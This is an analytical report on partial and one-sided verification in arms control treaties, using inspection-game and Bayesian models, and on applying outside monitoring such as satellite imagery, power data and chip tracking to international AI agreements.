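# Partial and one-sided verification in arms control and AI agreements

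## What verification is and the ways it can be partial

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. Few governments will take a rival's word that it has limited its missiles, stopped nuclear tests or destroyed its chemical weapons, so most agreements on these matters include ways to check, such as satellites, data exchanges and visits by inspectors. Ideally, the checks cover every party, every relevant place and every promise, on equal terms. Real arrangements often fall short because some states stay out, inspectors can enter only some places, or one side accepts inspection while the other does not. Verification is partial when it leaves out a state, territory or activity that matters to the agreement. The same gaps would appear if only some states signed an AI agreement, or if one AI company let in outside assessors and its competitors did not.

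Monitoring is the collection of information, by any means, about what a party is doing. Verification is the use of that information to judge whether the party is keeping an agreement. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats monitoring as one component of verification. A government can monitor anybody, but verification also requires an obligation to compare the information against. That obligation is usually in a treaty, though it can also come from a decision of the UN Security Council, as a panel of government experts pointed out in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Verification in all its aspects* (2008).

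### From a declaration to a response

Counting missiles at a military base shows how the steps work together. START, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear forces, is a convenient example because its rules were detailed.

Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress, puts treaty language at the core of verification, because inspectors cannot look for a violation until the treaty defines one. A limit on warheads, for example, is hard to check if the parties haven't agreed how to count them. START's negotiators settled this by attributing a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, so that every missile of that type counted the same, whatever it carried.

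Next comes the declaration, a party's own statement of what it has and where. Each side gave the other a database of its weapons, with numbers, types and locations. Suppose the entry for one base lists forty missiles of a type that counts as ten warheads apiece. (The figures are invented; the procedure is real.)

The other side now monitors the base. It begins with its national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote instruments, used without access to the other side's territory. Satellite photographs can show the launchers. They cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose, and for that somebody has to go and look. On-site inspection is a visit by inspectors to a facility, under agreed rules of access. START allowed each side up to ten warhead inspections a year, at short notice, with no more than two at any one base. The inspectors chose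 the missile, and the hosts did not know in advance which one it would be. The hosts could shield the front end to protect its design, as long as the inspectors could see that it carried no more warheads than the database attributed to it. (Under New START, the 2010 successor that has since expired, they had to cover each warhead separately, so that inspectors could count the actual number.)

The totals for the whole force came from the declarations and the satellites, not from the ten inspections a year, which could never have produced them. Each inspection tested the declaration at a point the host had not picked, which made it risky to load extra warheads anywhere.

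Some places need constant monitoring, and instruments do most of it. START provided for a fence around each plant that assembled mobile missiles, with a single gate for any vehicle large enough to carry a missile's first stage, and for scales and measuring devices at the gate. American inspectors staffed such a post at Votkinsk in Russia until December 2009. One of them called the work "very monotonous", since months could go by without a missile to inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a lighter version in its safeguards, the accounting and inspection of nuclear material, by placing tamper-proof cameras at sensitive spots in nuclear facilities.

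Suppose now that the inspectors see eleven warheads. Somebody has to decide what this means, and that decision is not technical. The eleventh object may be a decoy, or a clerk may have entered the wrong missile type in the database. *Verification*, a mid-1980s book by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), discusses false alarms at length. These are innocent events that look like violations. Analysts can screen them out by making the system less sensitive, but then they will also miss some real violations. The book also observes that in the later stages of verification, people can usually agree on what the evidence shows but have far more trouble agreeing on what it means. There is normally no judge to settle the matter. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that under the US-Soviet and US-Russian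 treaties, each side decided for itself whether the other was complying. International bodies such as the IAEA have a mandate to verify, but in the UN panel's view, their member states still have the final responsibility for judging compliance.

A government that suspects a violation can then respond by raising it quietly in the commission that most of these treaties set up for the purpose. It can also go public, adjust its own forces or, at the extreme, leave the treaty.

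In the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, remote monitoring settled the physical facts early, and the argument that followed was over what the radar was for and how much the breach mattered. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to be on the edge of each country and face outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States detected one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, far from the Soviet border. American officials raised it in the treaty's commission in 1983 and published the charge in 1984. The Soviet Union answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and only later admitted the violation and returned to compliance. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar mattered much militarily, since it was unsuited to guiding interceptors.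 They also note that the Reagan administration found the accusation useful, having just announced a missile defence programme of its own that was at odds with the same treaty.

### What the checking is for

The two purposes of verification are to deter cheating and to reassure the parties about one another. UNIDIR lists detection as a separate aim, but detection matters mostly for its effect on deterrence and reassurance.

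Verification can deter cheating without covering everything. A government considering cheating cannot be sure that it will go unnoticed, or for how long, and hiding things costs money. Woolf adds that concealment may also leave the cheat less confident in the military value of the hidden weapons. American officials in the 1970s called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they expected to catch any militarily significant violation in time to offset it. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification that would also catch militarily insignificant violations, on the grounds that a rival who breaks promises at will does political damage. In practice, the two standards were much the same when officials defended a treaty before the Senate. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated for Reagan, claimed "high confidence, not perfect confidence" for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.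 Deterrence depends on a government minding being caught, since one that is ready to bear the consequences will cheat under any inspection system.

Inspections give parties that are keeping their word a regular, official way to reassure others, and these parties can provide more reassurance by volunteering more than the rules require. The UN panel also warned that a state that avoids verification, or takes part only grudgingly, invites suspicion whether or not it has anything to hide. By the time START expired in 2009, the fear of hidden Soviet missiles had greatly diminished, and many analysts cited the habit of joint work between the two militaries as the main reason to continue inspections. A cheating state can abuse the process by submitting to inspection in order to be declared compliant, though UNIDIR considers this relatively rare.

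### Four ways of being incomplete

In this report, a verification system is partial if it has structural gaps, which better cameras or cleverer analysts would not close on their own. A small chance of missing a violation does not by itself make a system partial, since no system catches everything. There are four kinds of structural gap.

Verification is partial when some states stay out of a treaty, because a verification system cannot legally verify the compliance of a state that has promised nothing. Outsiders can still monitor such a state, but this is not verification. Landmine Monitor, a network of non-governmental organisations, has had researchers gathering facts in every country, including those outside the convention that bans landmines. If they find a state outside the convention laying mines, they may embarrass it, but they have not caught it breaking the convention.

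Verification is partial when inspectors may visit only some places. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and was under IAEA safeguards when its secret nuclear weapons programme came to light in 1991. Safeguards at the time concentrated in practice on declared material in declared facilities. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether a declaration is correct from whether it is complete. Inspectors who visit only declared sites can check that the declaration is correct but learn almost nothing about whether it is complete. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and broader access to places a state had not declared. Access can also be limited by territory, as in Korea in 1948, when United Nations observers could watch an election only in the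 south.

**Who is inspected.** The NPT obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, but it puts no such duty on the five members it recognises as nuclear powers. Usually in arms control, a party that wants to inspect the other side's bases has to open its own to the same degree. The NPT, which Mayhew and colleagues describe in their paper, is an exception to their statement a few pages later that "verification is never one-sided". The statement is close to true of treaties between two nuclear rivals, which they have in mind at that point. At the workshop behind the paper, participants from states without nuclear weapons raised a further imbalance, objecting that when the nuclear powers verify only one another, everybody else has to take the result on trust.

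**Which obligations are covered.** The Moscow Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to hold no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but it had no verification provisions. The START inspections, which were still running and which the Bush administration argued were sufficient, could not verify the limit because the new treaty had no agreed definition of the warheads it covered. Each side declared the number it chose to count, and the other could not confirm it. Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, told the Senate that neither side had an interest in evading the terms, because the treaty only wrote down cuts that both had already announced. He may well have been right, but this was an argument for doing without verification.

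Negotiators sometimes drop an obligation because they cannot verify it. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union considered banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections they would need to police underground ones. They instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from a distance, and left underground tests unrestricted. They could verify this treaty fairly well, but it covered less than a full ban. Comparing a treaty's obligations with its verification measures does not reveal what negotiators left out because they could not verify it.

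The four kinds of partiality vary independently, so calling an arrangement "partial" is not very informative without specifying which kind. The Moscow Treaty included both relevant states on equal terms, but nobody could check its central number. NPT inspectors carefully measure nuclear material in countries that have never wanted a bomb, but the treaty does not require inspections of the nuclear powers' military stockpiles.

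### Three meanings of "unilateral"

Writers on arms control use the word "unilateral" for three situations that have little in common.

UNIDIR describes verification as unilateral when a state relies on its own national technical means. SIPRI adds that the state's own intelligence services and ministries also analyse the pictures and decide what to do about them. Such monitoring is usually called "non-intrusive", a term SIPRI finds odd. It compares the watched state to a householder whose neighbours photograph the property from the air, listen to the telephone and question departing guests, all without entering the property. The watched side often helps a little, however. From 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, or to hide from them in ways that would impede verification.

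A party can also open its sites to inspection without requiring a rival to do the same. South Africa chose to give up its nuclear weapons programme, and in the 1990s it gave the IAEA "any time, anywhere" access so that inspectors could reconstruct what had gone on and satisfy themselves that nothing remained. Such access is a voluntary offer when nothing obliges the party to grant it.

The remaining and harshest sense is verification imposed by the Security Council, which can impose what UNIDIR calls "unilateral disarmament measures" on a state and send inspectors to check that it complies. The Council did this to Iraq, using the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) and then its replacement, UNMOVIC.

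These situations produce different evidence. A government that watches from outside needs no permission, but it sees only what is visible from there. A willing host can let inspectors into its buildings and archives, but will usually have some say over how much access they get. Inspectors with a Security Council mandate may have wide formal powers but face a host with strong reasons to obstruct them. Some cases involve both consent and pressure. Iran, for example, negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal and agreed to one-sided inspection, but did so under heavy sanctions.

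## What can be learned and deterred when only part is inspected

Inspectors who search half a country and find nothing learn something, but how much depends less on how well they searched than on where a cheater would have put prohibited items.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Let p be the prior, meaning the chance of a violation as analysts judge it before anybody looks. Let s be the chance that a violation, if there is one, lies in the area open to inspectors, and d the chance that they find it there. If inspectors never raise false alarms, a clean inspection leaves a chance of violation equal to

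p(1 − sd) / (1 − psd)

This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Among 1,000 countries with p = 0.3, s = 0.5 and d = 0.9, 300 are cheating, 150 of them in the open area, and the inspectors catch 135. That leaves 865 countries with a clean report, of which 165, or 0.19, are cheating. If only a tenth of violations were in the open area (s = 0.1), the inspectors would catch 27 cheats, and 273 of the remaining 973 countries, or 0.28, would be cheating. A clean report from equally good inspectors would then lower the estimate only from 0.30 to 0.28.

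| Chance that a violation would lie in the open area (s) | Chance of violation after a clean inspection, d = 0.9 | The same with perfect inspectors, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

Better instruments only raise d, and the last column shows how little that helps. Repeat visits have the same limit, since a tenth clean report from the same open area still provides no evidence about the closed one. To do much better, inspectors need access to more of the places where a violation might be.

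Analysts don't measure s but estimate it from what they believe about the other side's habits, so two of them can read the same clean report and reach different conclusions. Before the 2003 war, for example, American intelligence concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes this conclusion as resting almost entirely on presumption. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before 1991 and most of its biological programme for years afterwards, so the lack of direct evidence did not surprise the analysts. They had set the chance of finding anything close to zero, so finding nothing barely changed their prior belief. They reasoned correctly from that prior, but it was wrong, because Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and they had left themselves almost no way to find that out.

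American officials also took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. Whether a refusal is evidence depends on how often an innocent government would refuse too. In an invented example, the probability of a violation is 0.3 before any refusal, and a violator would turn inspectors away nine times in ten. If an innocent government would do so one time in ten, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 0.3 to 0.79. If an innocent government would do so eight times in ten, because it has other secrets in the same buildings, a refusal raises it only to 0.33. Iraq did have such secrets, as described below.

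A government also has to judge whether 0.19 is low enough, because the calculation doesn't set a threshold. In 1963, the Soviet Union and the United States failed to agree on inspections for a full test ban. Moscow was offering three a year and Washington was asking for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) observes that neither number came from a technical expert. Both were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

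### Deterring a cheat who can move

A government that means to cheat chooses where to do it, and it will prefer a place that inspectors cannot enter. So s depends on the government's choice, though we have treated it as fixed until now, as if violations were located at random. This makes the problem a game between the government and the inspectors.

Mathematicians have studied inspection games since the 1960s, at first for Cold War treaties. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as finding an inspection scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the simplest version of the game. A violator gains 2 if the inspector doesn't visit and loses 1 if she does. The inspector loses 2 if she misses a violation, gains 1 if she catches one and loses 1 if she visits somebody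 innocent. Neither player can settle on one course, because if the inspector always visits, nobody violates and the visits are pointless, but if she stops visiting, the other player gains by violating again. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both act at random. She visits two times in three, and he violates one time in four.

If the penalty for a violation doubles in this game, the inspector responds to the weaker temptation by cutting visits to one in two, so violations stay at one in four. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to George Tsebelis, who first applied such games to criminal justice.

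An inspector does better if she can commit to a random schedule beforehand. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses inspectors who have fewer visits than there are periods to cover, while the other side counts the visits. In an example with two months and one visit, a violator gains 1 if missed and loses 1 if caught. If the visit comes in the first month, he can violate in the second without being caught. The inspector should therefore visit in the first month with probability one third, which makes both months equally attractive to him. If she has committed to that schedule, he acts legally while she has a visit left. Once she has used it, he can violate uninspected for the remaining time, as he could in an area closed to inspectors.

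The model can be extended to give the cheat a place to hide. It assumes that the chances of detection are fixed and that the cheat knows them, as if the inspector had committed to them in advance. Cheating brings a gain of G if undetected and a loss of L if detected, while compliance brings 0. If violations in the open area are detected with probability d, a cheat who stays there can expect (1 − d)G − dL. With G = 10 and L = 20, this is negative when d exceeds one third, so inspectors who find nine in ten violations there detect far more than they need to deter him.

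He can also move to the closed area. This costs him k, for duplicate buildings, secrecy and delay, and monitoring from outside finds him there with chance e. His expected payoff is then (1 − e)G − eL − k, and the risk of discovery deters the move only if

e ≥ (G − k) / (G + L)

With k = 2, e must reach 8/30, or about 0.27, to deter the cheat from moving. If satellites and informants would find a hidden site only one time in ten, moving is worth 5 to him, so he moves. The condition does not depend on d, the chance of detection in the open area. Raising d from 0.9 to 0.99 further discourages cheating there, which he had already ruled out, but does not affect whether he moves.

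Inspecting the open area lowers the probability of detection that outside monitoring needs to deter cheating. Without inspection, the cheat could stay where he was and avoid the cost of moving, k, so monitoring would need a one-in-three chance of finding him there. With inspection, a 0.27 chance of finding him in the closed area is enough. This reduction equals k/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating and L is the penalty if caught. It is large when moving is expensive, as for a shipyard that builds battleships, and negligible when moving is cheap, as for a laboratory bench. If k is as large as G, moving is never worthwhile, even if nobody is watching the closed area. A heavier penalty also helps (with L = 40, the threshold drops to 0.16), in contrast to Tsebelis's result, because here the inspector does not respond by inspecting less.

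The game also changes what a clean report means. If moving pays, cheats have moved, so s is close to zero and a clean report provides almost no information. The same is likely if the host alone decides what to open, since a cheating host would leave the violation out. But if moving does not pay, the inspections may be preventing violations even though every report is clean.

The model is crude, and its numbers are invented. Nobody can measure how much a secret weapon is worth to a government, or how much being caught would harm it. That harm depends on other governments, which may not respond at all. Deterrence also depends on the cheat's own estimate of e, and a state with very good satellites may not want to reveal how good they are. The model also leaves out timing, even though discovering a bomb after it is built is not much use. False alarms would weaken deterrence, because a government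 that expects to be punished anyway has less reason to comply. But the model may understate the value of inspections by treating d and e as unrelated. Inspectors who know a country's declared plants well could help analysts recognise an undeclared one in a photograph.

### Why states refuse to open up

In the model, the host loses nothing by opening an area to inspection. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman think such losses are the main reason arms control is so rare.

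An arms race consumes money that both sides could keep if they agreed on the outcome without running it. Fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation for their failure to agree, can't fully account for it, since a state can dispel that fear by letting the other side look. In the paper's formal model, one state may arm while another watches it and can respond with weapons of its own or with war. If the watcher's own intelligence is good enough relative to the temptation to cheat, the two can make a deal without inspections. If it isn't, the first state can admit inspectors. If inspectors learned only whether the state was complying, some deal would always be available, however strong the temptation, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

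This result holds because, under perfect monitoring, a state that cheats is in the same position as one that arms openly without a deal. The watcher is therefore no worse off for making the deal, and both states save the cost of arming until one cheats.

Inspectors see more than what they came to check. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons also shows them how to attack it. A deal therefore needs enough access for the watcher to trust it, but not so much that the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the watcher needs a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation and the host can safely allow access that gives 70 per cent, a deal is possible. If the host can safely allow only enough access for 40 per cent, no deal is possible, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

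The naval treaties signed at Washington and London between the world wars limited large warships without any inspections. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear if any country started building a battleship. But limits on armies and air forces needed inspectors, because reservists looked like civilians and aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". France in particular might have concluded that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was worthless.

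In the early 1980s, during talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. Under the more limited terms of the 1987 INF Treaty, American inspectors got access to one Soviet production facility, where they could use a sensor to tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

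The evidence is weakened by its reliance on officials' judgments of how severe the trade-off was, because officials have other reasons to refuse inspections. In the online appendix to their article, Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, expecting Moscow to refuse and take the blame. Soviet leaders decided in the mid-1980s that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet military power. The danger that stopped the first round of talks therefore depended partly on who was assessing it. The theory also assumes that both sides would want a deal if they could find a safe one. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first, and that it was missing at the time of writing.

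### When only one side is exposed

Coe and Vaynman's main model is already one-sided: one state inspects the other. Iraq after 1991 fits it most closely. While UN inspectors looked for weapons, the United States was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam lived in palaces large enough to hide a weapons programme, and the security office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes was also responsible for his personal safety. Nearly all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to sites of this sort. Inspecting the United States in return would not have made Saddam safe, because he feared a coup at home.

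It is tempting to think that mutual inspection solves the problem, because each side then holds something over the other. The appendix has a version of the model in which both states can arm and both can open up, and if the trade-off is too severe for either of them, no deal exists. Reciprocity therefore adds a second government that has to be able to bear exposure, whereas a one-sided arrangement needs only one. The inspected side pays for this, because the model assumes that a state does at least as well in a conflict when only its opponent is open as when both are. Reciprocity also protects the host less than one might expect, since a state that plans to attack can first close its own doors. (In the model, exposure ends at that point. Real inspectors do not forget what they have seen.)

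Two states inspected under the same rules may not reveal equally much. In 1951 the CIA assessed whether the United States or the Soviet Union would learn more from inspecting the other. It expected the United States to gain more general background, on economic conditions and the quality of Soviet weapons and training, because Soviet society was so closed. On atomic research it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily", since Moscow knew little about American work from its own sources. Daley argues that a state leading in AI development has little reason to join a monitoring arrangement if it expects its lead to be lasting and decisive, because giving rivals early warning would weaken its advantage. A state that is behind might welcome the arrangement.

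This suggests that one-sided inspection is easiest to accept where the host keeps few other secrets near the thing being checked, as at a civilian plant in a country with a free press. Elsewhere, the host can protect its secrets by insisting on inspectors from a third party who report only on compliance, though it might not trust them, given that spies infiltrated the inspection teams in Iraq. More often, it keeps inspectors away from its most sensitive sites. This restriction may make the arrangement possible, but it lowers s, the chance that a violation would be where inspectors can look, so deterrence depends more on outside monitoring and the cost of moving the violation elsewhere.

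### What the treaty data add

In April 2026 the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which keeps a database of arms control agreements, held a research sprint for about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students. Two of the resulting analyses deal with verification. Each was done in two days, so their figures are more useful for raising questions than for settling them.

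*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examined who inspects whom in a sample of 99 mechanisms for checking compliance, drawn from 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Inspectors from an international institution did the work 47.4 per cent of the time in multilateral treaties and 4.9 per cent of the time in bilateral ones. Such institutions also used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. The contrast is believable, but the examples given for the ten clauses are all treaties between Washington and Moscow, so these figures are better evidence about that relationship than about bilateral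 treaties in general. The categories also don't separate mutual from one-sided inspection.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for the intensity of their verification. The score combines six variables:

- the number of verification mechanisms (weight 2.0);
- the depth of inspectors' access (2.0);
- whether inspections are automatic or the host can delay or refuse them (1.5);
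- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover (1.5);
- the independence of the inspectors (a lower weight);
- provisions on national technical means (also a lower weight).

The authors chose the weights themselves. They are open about this, and their online tool lets users change the weights and see the ranking shift. Because the scores depend on these choices, their decimals don't reflect real precision.

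| Agreement | Intensity score | Who accepted inspection |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 | Both sides |
| New START | 56.84 | Both sides |
| INF | 53.74 | Both sides |
| Iran deal (2015) | 48.82 | Iran only |
| Open Skies | 36.47 | All members, by overflight |

Treaties on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on less dangerous ones, with many exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. The Antarctic Treaty scored 17.35, although the Soviet Union accepted on-site inspection in Antarctica in 1959, decades before it agreed to any at home. The Soviet Union had no military secrets there to protect, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off barely applied.

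Wan and colleagues attribute the four highest scores to "political symmetry". They argue that the Americans and the Soviets had equal incentive and capability to demand rigorous checks of each other. This is plausible for START I, New START and INF, but it fits the one-sided Iran deal poorly. The score also could not have been used to test the idea, since none of its six variables records whether inspection runs in one direction or both.

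The trade-off between transparency and security explains the Iran nuclear deal better. Coe and Vaynman point out that the deal allowed quite comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, where inspections posed little risk of revealing other secrets. It did not allow such monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives of the kind a nuclear weapon needs. Easy access to those bases could have given the United States a list of targets.

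## Monitoring a country from outside, without its consent

A government that monitors another from outside depends on signals that leave the country on their own. Light from a missile silo reaches a camera in orbit, the tremor from an underground explosion reaches seismometers on other continents, and a missile on a test flight broadcasts data that a foreign antenna can record. In the last section's model, this monitoring determined e, the chance of finding a violation in an area closed to inspectors.

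Better instruments raise e only if innocent activity doesn't produce the same signal. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos and biotechnology. Silos are large, fixed in place and distinctive, so analysts can count them in photographs. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and even a flawless photograph would not help analysts tell which.

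### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests in the open air are easy to identify from abroad because the wind carries radioactive debris across borders, where other governments can sample it. An underground test leaves most of its debris in the rock, but it also causes a tremor. Seismologists can locate a tremor by comparing when its waves reach several stations, and estimate its strength from the size of the waves. In the early 1960s, they could not always tell whether an earthquake or a bomb had caused it. Each side therefore had a list of suspicious tremors from outside monitoring, and someone had to visit the site to find out what had caused a doubtful one.

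This was the background to the haggling of early 1963 between Moscow's three visits a year and Washington's seven. The value of a quota depends on how long the list is. The table gives the chance that inspectors visit the site of at least one secret test if they pick tremors at random. (The numbers of tests and tremors are invented.)

| Secret tests and suspicious tremors in a year | Three visits | Seven visits |
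|---|---|---|
| 1 test among 100 tremors | 3% | 7% |
| 5 tests among 100 tremors | 14% | 31% |
| 1 test among 20 tremors | 15% | 35% |
| 5 tests among 20 tremors | 60% | 92% |

Four extra inspections help, but cutting the list of tremors from 100 to 20 helps more, and that work fell to seismologists. A government that needs a series of tests also runs a much greater risk of being caught than one that needs a single test. Real inspectors would choose sites better than at random, though they might also visit the right site and find nothing.

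People who had already made up their minds used the uncertainty to support their positions. In principle, a tester could muffle an explosion so that it registered as a smaller tremor. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes how opponents of a full ban assumed the geology and engineering most favorable to cheating, and treated any remaining chance of evasion as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how hard this would be and what would happen to a government caught cheating. Both sides made technical claims, but the science did not settle which standard of verification to use.

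A compromise on five visits might still not have produced a full ban, because the United States and the Soviet Union also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. In August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground tests and so required no inspections on their territory. The two superpowers continued testing underground until the early 1990s. Meanwhile, seismology improved, and an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing the ideas behind today's global seismic network.

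### How satellites came under treaty protection

Also in 1963, the Soviet Union stopped objecting to American spy satellites. It had shot down a U-2 spy plane over its territory three years earlier, and Washington expected it to treat satellites the same way. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of SIPRI's book on verification, describes how the Americans prepared by promoting the benefits of surveying crops and climate from orbit, forbidding officials to reveal how much the satellites could see, and starting work on an anti-satellite weapon, partly to threaten retaliation. Moscow at first called the satellites a breach of international law, then dropped the complaint without explanation. SIPRI's best guess is that Soviet leaders realised how much they would gain from satellites of their own. Washington's official silence about the satellites, which lasted until 1978, probably made the change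 easier for them.

In 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the SALT I interim agreement on long-range missiles put into writing, for the first time, promises not to interfere with monitoring or deliberately hide things from it. From then on, a government that hid a missile site from the cameras could be breaking a treaty even if the site was legal.

The treaties protected national technical means but never defined the term or mentioned satellites. American officials did not want to list their more secret instruments, and an incomplete list might have left some of them unprotected. American negotiators also suspected that Moscow would never accept a definition that covered US listening posts in third countries. The vague wording could cover new instruments, but it left no agreed line between verification and spying. A 1979 Soviet article on space law argued that satellites could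 not lawfully be used to collect intelligence beyond what a treaty required, though a single photograph can serve both verification and spying.

The dispute over missile telemetry shows how a country can obstruct monitoring from outside. Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. The United States intercepted it to estimate a missile's throw-weight, roughly the load it can carry, which the SALT II agreement of 1979 limited. The same data also helped the Americans estimate the missile's accuracy, which no treaty limited. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s after learning through espionage how much the Americans were intercepting. SALT II allowed encryption unless it impeded verification, but each side could interpret that condition in its own favour. The United States never ratified the agreement, yet by 1984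 President Reagan was accusing Moscow of violating the encryption rule. SIPRI suspects that satellite photography won acceptance partly because it was hard to stop without attacking the satellite. Radio signals are easy to encrypt, so monitoring telemetry depended much more on the other side's restraint.

SIPRI reports that many states without satellites found the arrangement highly unsatisfactory and wanted an international system. They could not check the superpowers' compliance themselves, and the superpowers' satellites were photographing crises and conflicts all over the world. Commercial imagery has since weakened the objection. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives prices from about $15 per square kilometre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the example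 of the Open Nuclear Network, a non-governmental body that used such images to find new tunnelling and drilling at China's Lop Nur test site. Signals collection and spies are still out of reach for most countries.

### Data centres seen from above

A country that has signed no AI agreement has not promised to avoid concealment. A government watching it can therefore rely on the tolerance for satellites that dates from 1963, but not on the protection added in 1972. This is monitoring rather than verification, and the watching government aims to learn how much computing power the country has and where it is.

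Large data centres are easy to spot. According to the Federation of American Scientists, images with a resolution of 50 centimetres show the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and the large fans of cooling towers. Analysts work partly by elimination. A building of the right size with lorries at loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse. Features vary by country. In the Gulf, for instance, the substation may be indoors because of the heat. Repeated images show construction over time. Analysts can also use images to check an owner's claims. In case studies of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the images did not match company announcements.

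Analysts can't see the chips in images of a data centre, so they infer them from other evidence, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. The research organisation measures the cooling equipment in the images, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and combines the result with building permits and hardware specifications. It reports its estimate in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, that would do the same work.

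The last step can go badly wrong if the permits and specifications are missing, as they may be in a secretive country. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* lists a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 megawatts (MW) and 818,000 H100-equivalents, and one in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene has over 50 per cent more computing capacity per megawatt. An analyst who knew only a site's power and assumed the wrong kind of chip could misjudge its computing capacity by that much.

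### Following the power and the chips

An outside monitor can also look for data centres by their power demand. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. That is a lot for one building, but it would not show up in national statistics. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates 30,000 MW with 2.5 per cent of China's power capacity, which makes 130 MW about a hundredth of one per cent. The monitor therefore needs local records, which requires a utility company's help or espionage. It must then distinguish data centres from other customers whose demand stays flat day and night, such as cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, some drawing as much as 500 MW.

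Counting chips as they leave the factory avoids having to search for the buildings that house them. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory that goes with them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's figures to put the world total at 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Researchers working from public sources had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to the company that owned them, but knowing the owner does not reveal where the chips are. They had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, though that search covered only large sites.

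Customs and financial records can provide some of the missing information, for example by showing that a country imports far more chips than its known data centres need. They are less useful for tracking smuggled chips, and even less useful for chips a country makes itself. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore estimates China's total in two ways, by counting chips procured through every possible channel and by estimating what the country's AI models would need for training and use. Agreement between the two estimates would increase confidence in the total. If demand came out well above supply, some chips would be missing from the count.

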